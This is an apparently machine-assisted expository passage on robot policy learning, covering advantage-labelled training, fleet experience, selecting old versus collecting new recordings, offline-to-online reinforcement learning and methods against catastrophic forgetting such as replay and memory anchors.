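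For example, suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten, so the actions have an advantage of +10. If the second prediction is 105 instead, the advantage is −15. The team labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise, but always labels human corrections "positive". The policy trains on all the data with these labels, and when it runs, the team gives it the "positive" label as an input. The team can keep the failures in the training data because the labels separate bad actions from good ones in similar states.

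On varied laundry and espresso, the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One policy made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The team found that a single round of practice was often enough for a large improvement.

Several robots can share what they learn. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that practised eight real tasks, including restocking groceries, with occasional human help. A single policy trained on their combined experience averaged a 95% success rate, with the largest gains on tasks lasting three to five minutes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this to as many as 96 robots, with no further human demonstrations of the right action.

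### What each approach can fix

Selection and collection solve different problems, so the better choice depends on why the policy fails.

| Problem | Choosing among old recordings | Collecting new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Similar states with the wrong actions | Can remove them | Adds correct examples, but the wrong ones remain |
| Too few good examples among many poor ones | Can give them more weight | Adds more good examples |
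| No recordings of some states | Cannot help | Helps if the robot or operator reaches those states |
| Overestimated values for untried actions | Can only discourage those actions | Reveals what the actions do |
| Changed physics, such as a heavier arm | Helps only if some recordings match | Records the new physics |

A team can often tell whether to choose among old recordings or collect new ones by running the current policy and checking how well the log covers the states where it fails. If the log covers those states well, the recordings may contradict each other, and a few days of computing to choose among them could be enough. If the log barely covers them, searching it again is unlikely to help. After a hardware upgrade, the team has to decide how much new data to collect before adding the old, and Wang and colleagues proposed a rule for this.

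Selecting from a large outside collection can fill gaps in a robot's own log, but only with states that someone has already recorded. The Tiago robot had 20 demonstrations of its own, and DataMIL raised its success rate from 33.3% to 64.1% using recordings of other robots, which included states missing from Tiago's log.

New data from running the current policy is concentrated on the states the policy will meet, but it can still miss parts of the task that the policy never reaches. If a robot always drops the cup before getting to the cupboard, its own attempts will contain nothing about opening the door until the robot grasps better or a person takes over.

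### Moving from offline to online learning

Starting from an offline policy makes practice faster and safer than starting from random movements. However, according to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment, and further training sometimes makes them worse. The results vary with the algorithm, its settings and the environment. Testing several candidate policies before choosing one takes robot time that could have gone to practice, so the paper's method divides a limited budget between testing and practice.

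Caution during offline training can make later improvement harder. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy which will keep learning should keep some chance of trying actions that the log doesn't cover. If a useful action has a 1% chance in a certain state, the robot will try it about once in 100 visits. If offline training has cut that chance to 0.001%, the robot will need about 100,000 visits to try it once. Their case is an argument supported by other studies. A robot that might break something still has good reason to avoid untested actions.

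The old data may also be unavailable later, for example because it is too large to store on the robot. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that keep a separate model of the recorded behaviour and use it to guide the policy. If this model keeps learning after the old data is gone, it fits the robot's narrow recent experience. The robot's actions then become less varied, so it gathers even narrower data. Freezing the model at the end of offline training broke this cycle and substantially improved learning in seven groups of simulated tasks.

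Random exploration may be unacceptable while a robot is doing its job, so Yoon and Seo's robot updates its policy only when it detects unfamiliar conditions. It then learns to imitate its own recent actions, giving more weight to those that a classifier rates as expert-like. In simulated tests with added noise, this method adapted better than those they compared it with. However, the classifier has to rate actions in the conditions where it has the least data.

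### Keeping old skills

Training on newly collected data can make a policy lose skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RECALL* (2026) tested this with simulated recoveries from failure. A policy trained only on the new recoveries soon could no longer do the tasks it had been good at, and its overall success rate fell far below its starting level. Training on old and new data together gave 95.6% success on the old tasks and 49.2% on the tasks with new recoveries.

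Mixing in old data is a form of experience replay, and the amount needed may be small. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found little or no forgetting when the stored sample was about 20% of the full dataset. With about 0.2%, or ten recorded steps, every model forgot something, but the one pretrained on large robot datasets forgot less.

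Forgetting also depends on where the new data comes from. In *VLA-OPD* (2026), training on a fixed set of new recordings improved the tasks in the set, but success on some other tasks fell almost to zero. Training on the policy's own runs largely avoided this, probably because those runs stay closer to what the policy already does. Forgetting can still happen, though. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) warns that a policy trained in simulation can forget what it learned there when it simply continues learning on a real robot. Amin and colleagues guard against gradual drift by restarting each round from the original pretrained model and training it on all the data collected so far for the task.

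The choice of old recordings matters most when a new task resembles an old one but needs different actions. In one simulated sequence from Du and colleagues, a robot learned to put cream cheese in a bowl, then to put the bowl on a plate. After learning the second task, it began picking up the bowl in the first task too, and its success on the first task fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Most other pairs of tasks barely affected each other.

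Du and colleagues look for what they call memory anchors, the old recordings that best prevent this. They find moments in the new task that the current policy represents much like moments in old tasks. From these, they keep the ones where the policy's action differs most from the new demonstration, then retrieve the old recordings closest to those moments. The method uses similarity to find conflicts, which ordinary retrieval risks adding.

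When the team excluded the top 10% of anchors before drawing a random sample of 1,000 old records, forgetting rose more than 4.5-fold. Reserving 10% of a small sample for anchors cut forgetting by 63% in the pairs of tasks that conflicted most. On a real robot, this approach raised total success to 1.7 times the level with random sampling. Each round of training needs only a small sample, but the team has to keep the full archive because it can't know which old recordings will become anchors until it has the new task's data.
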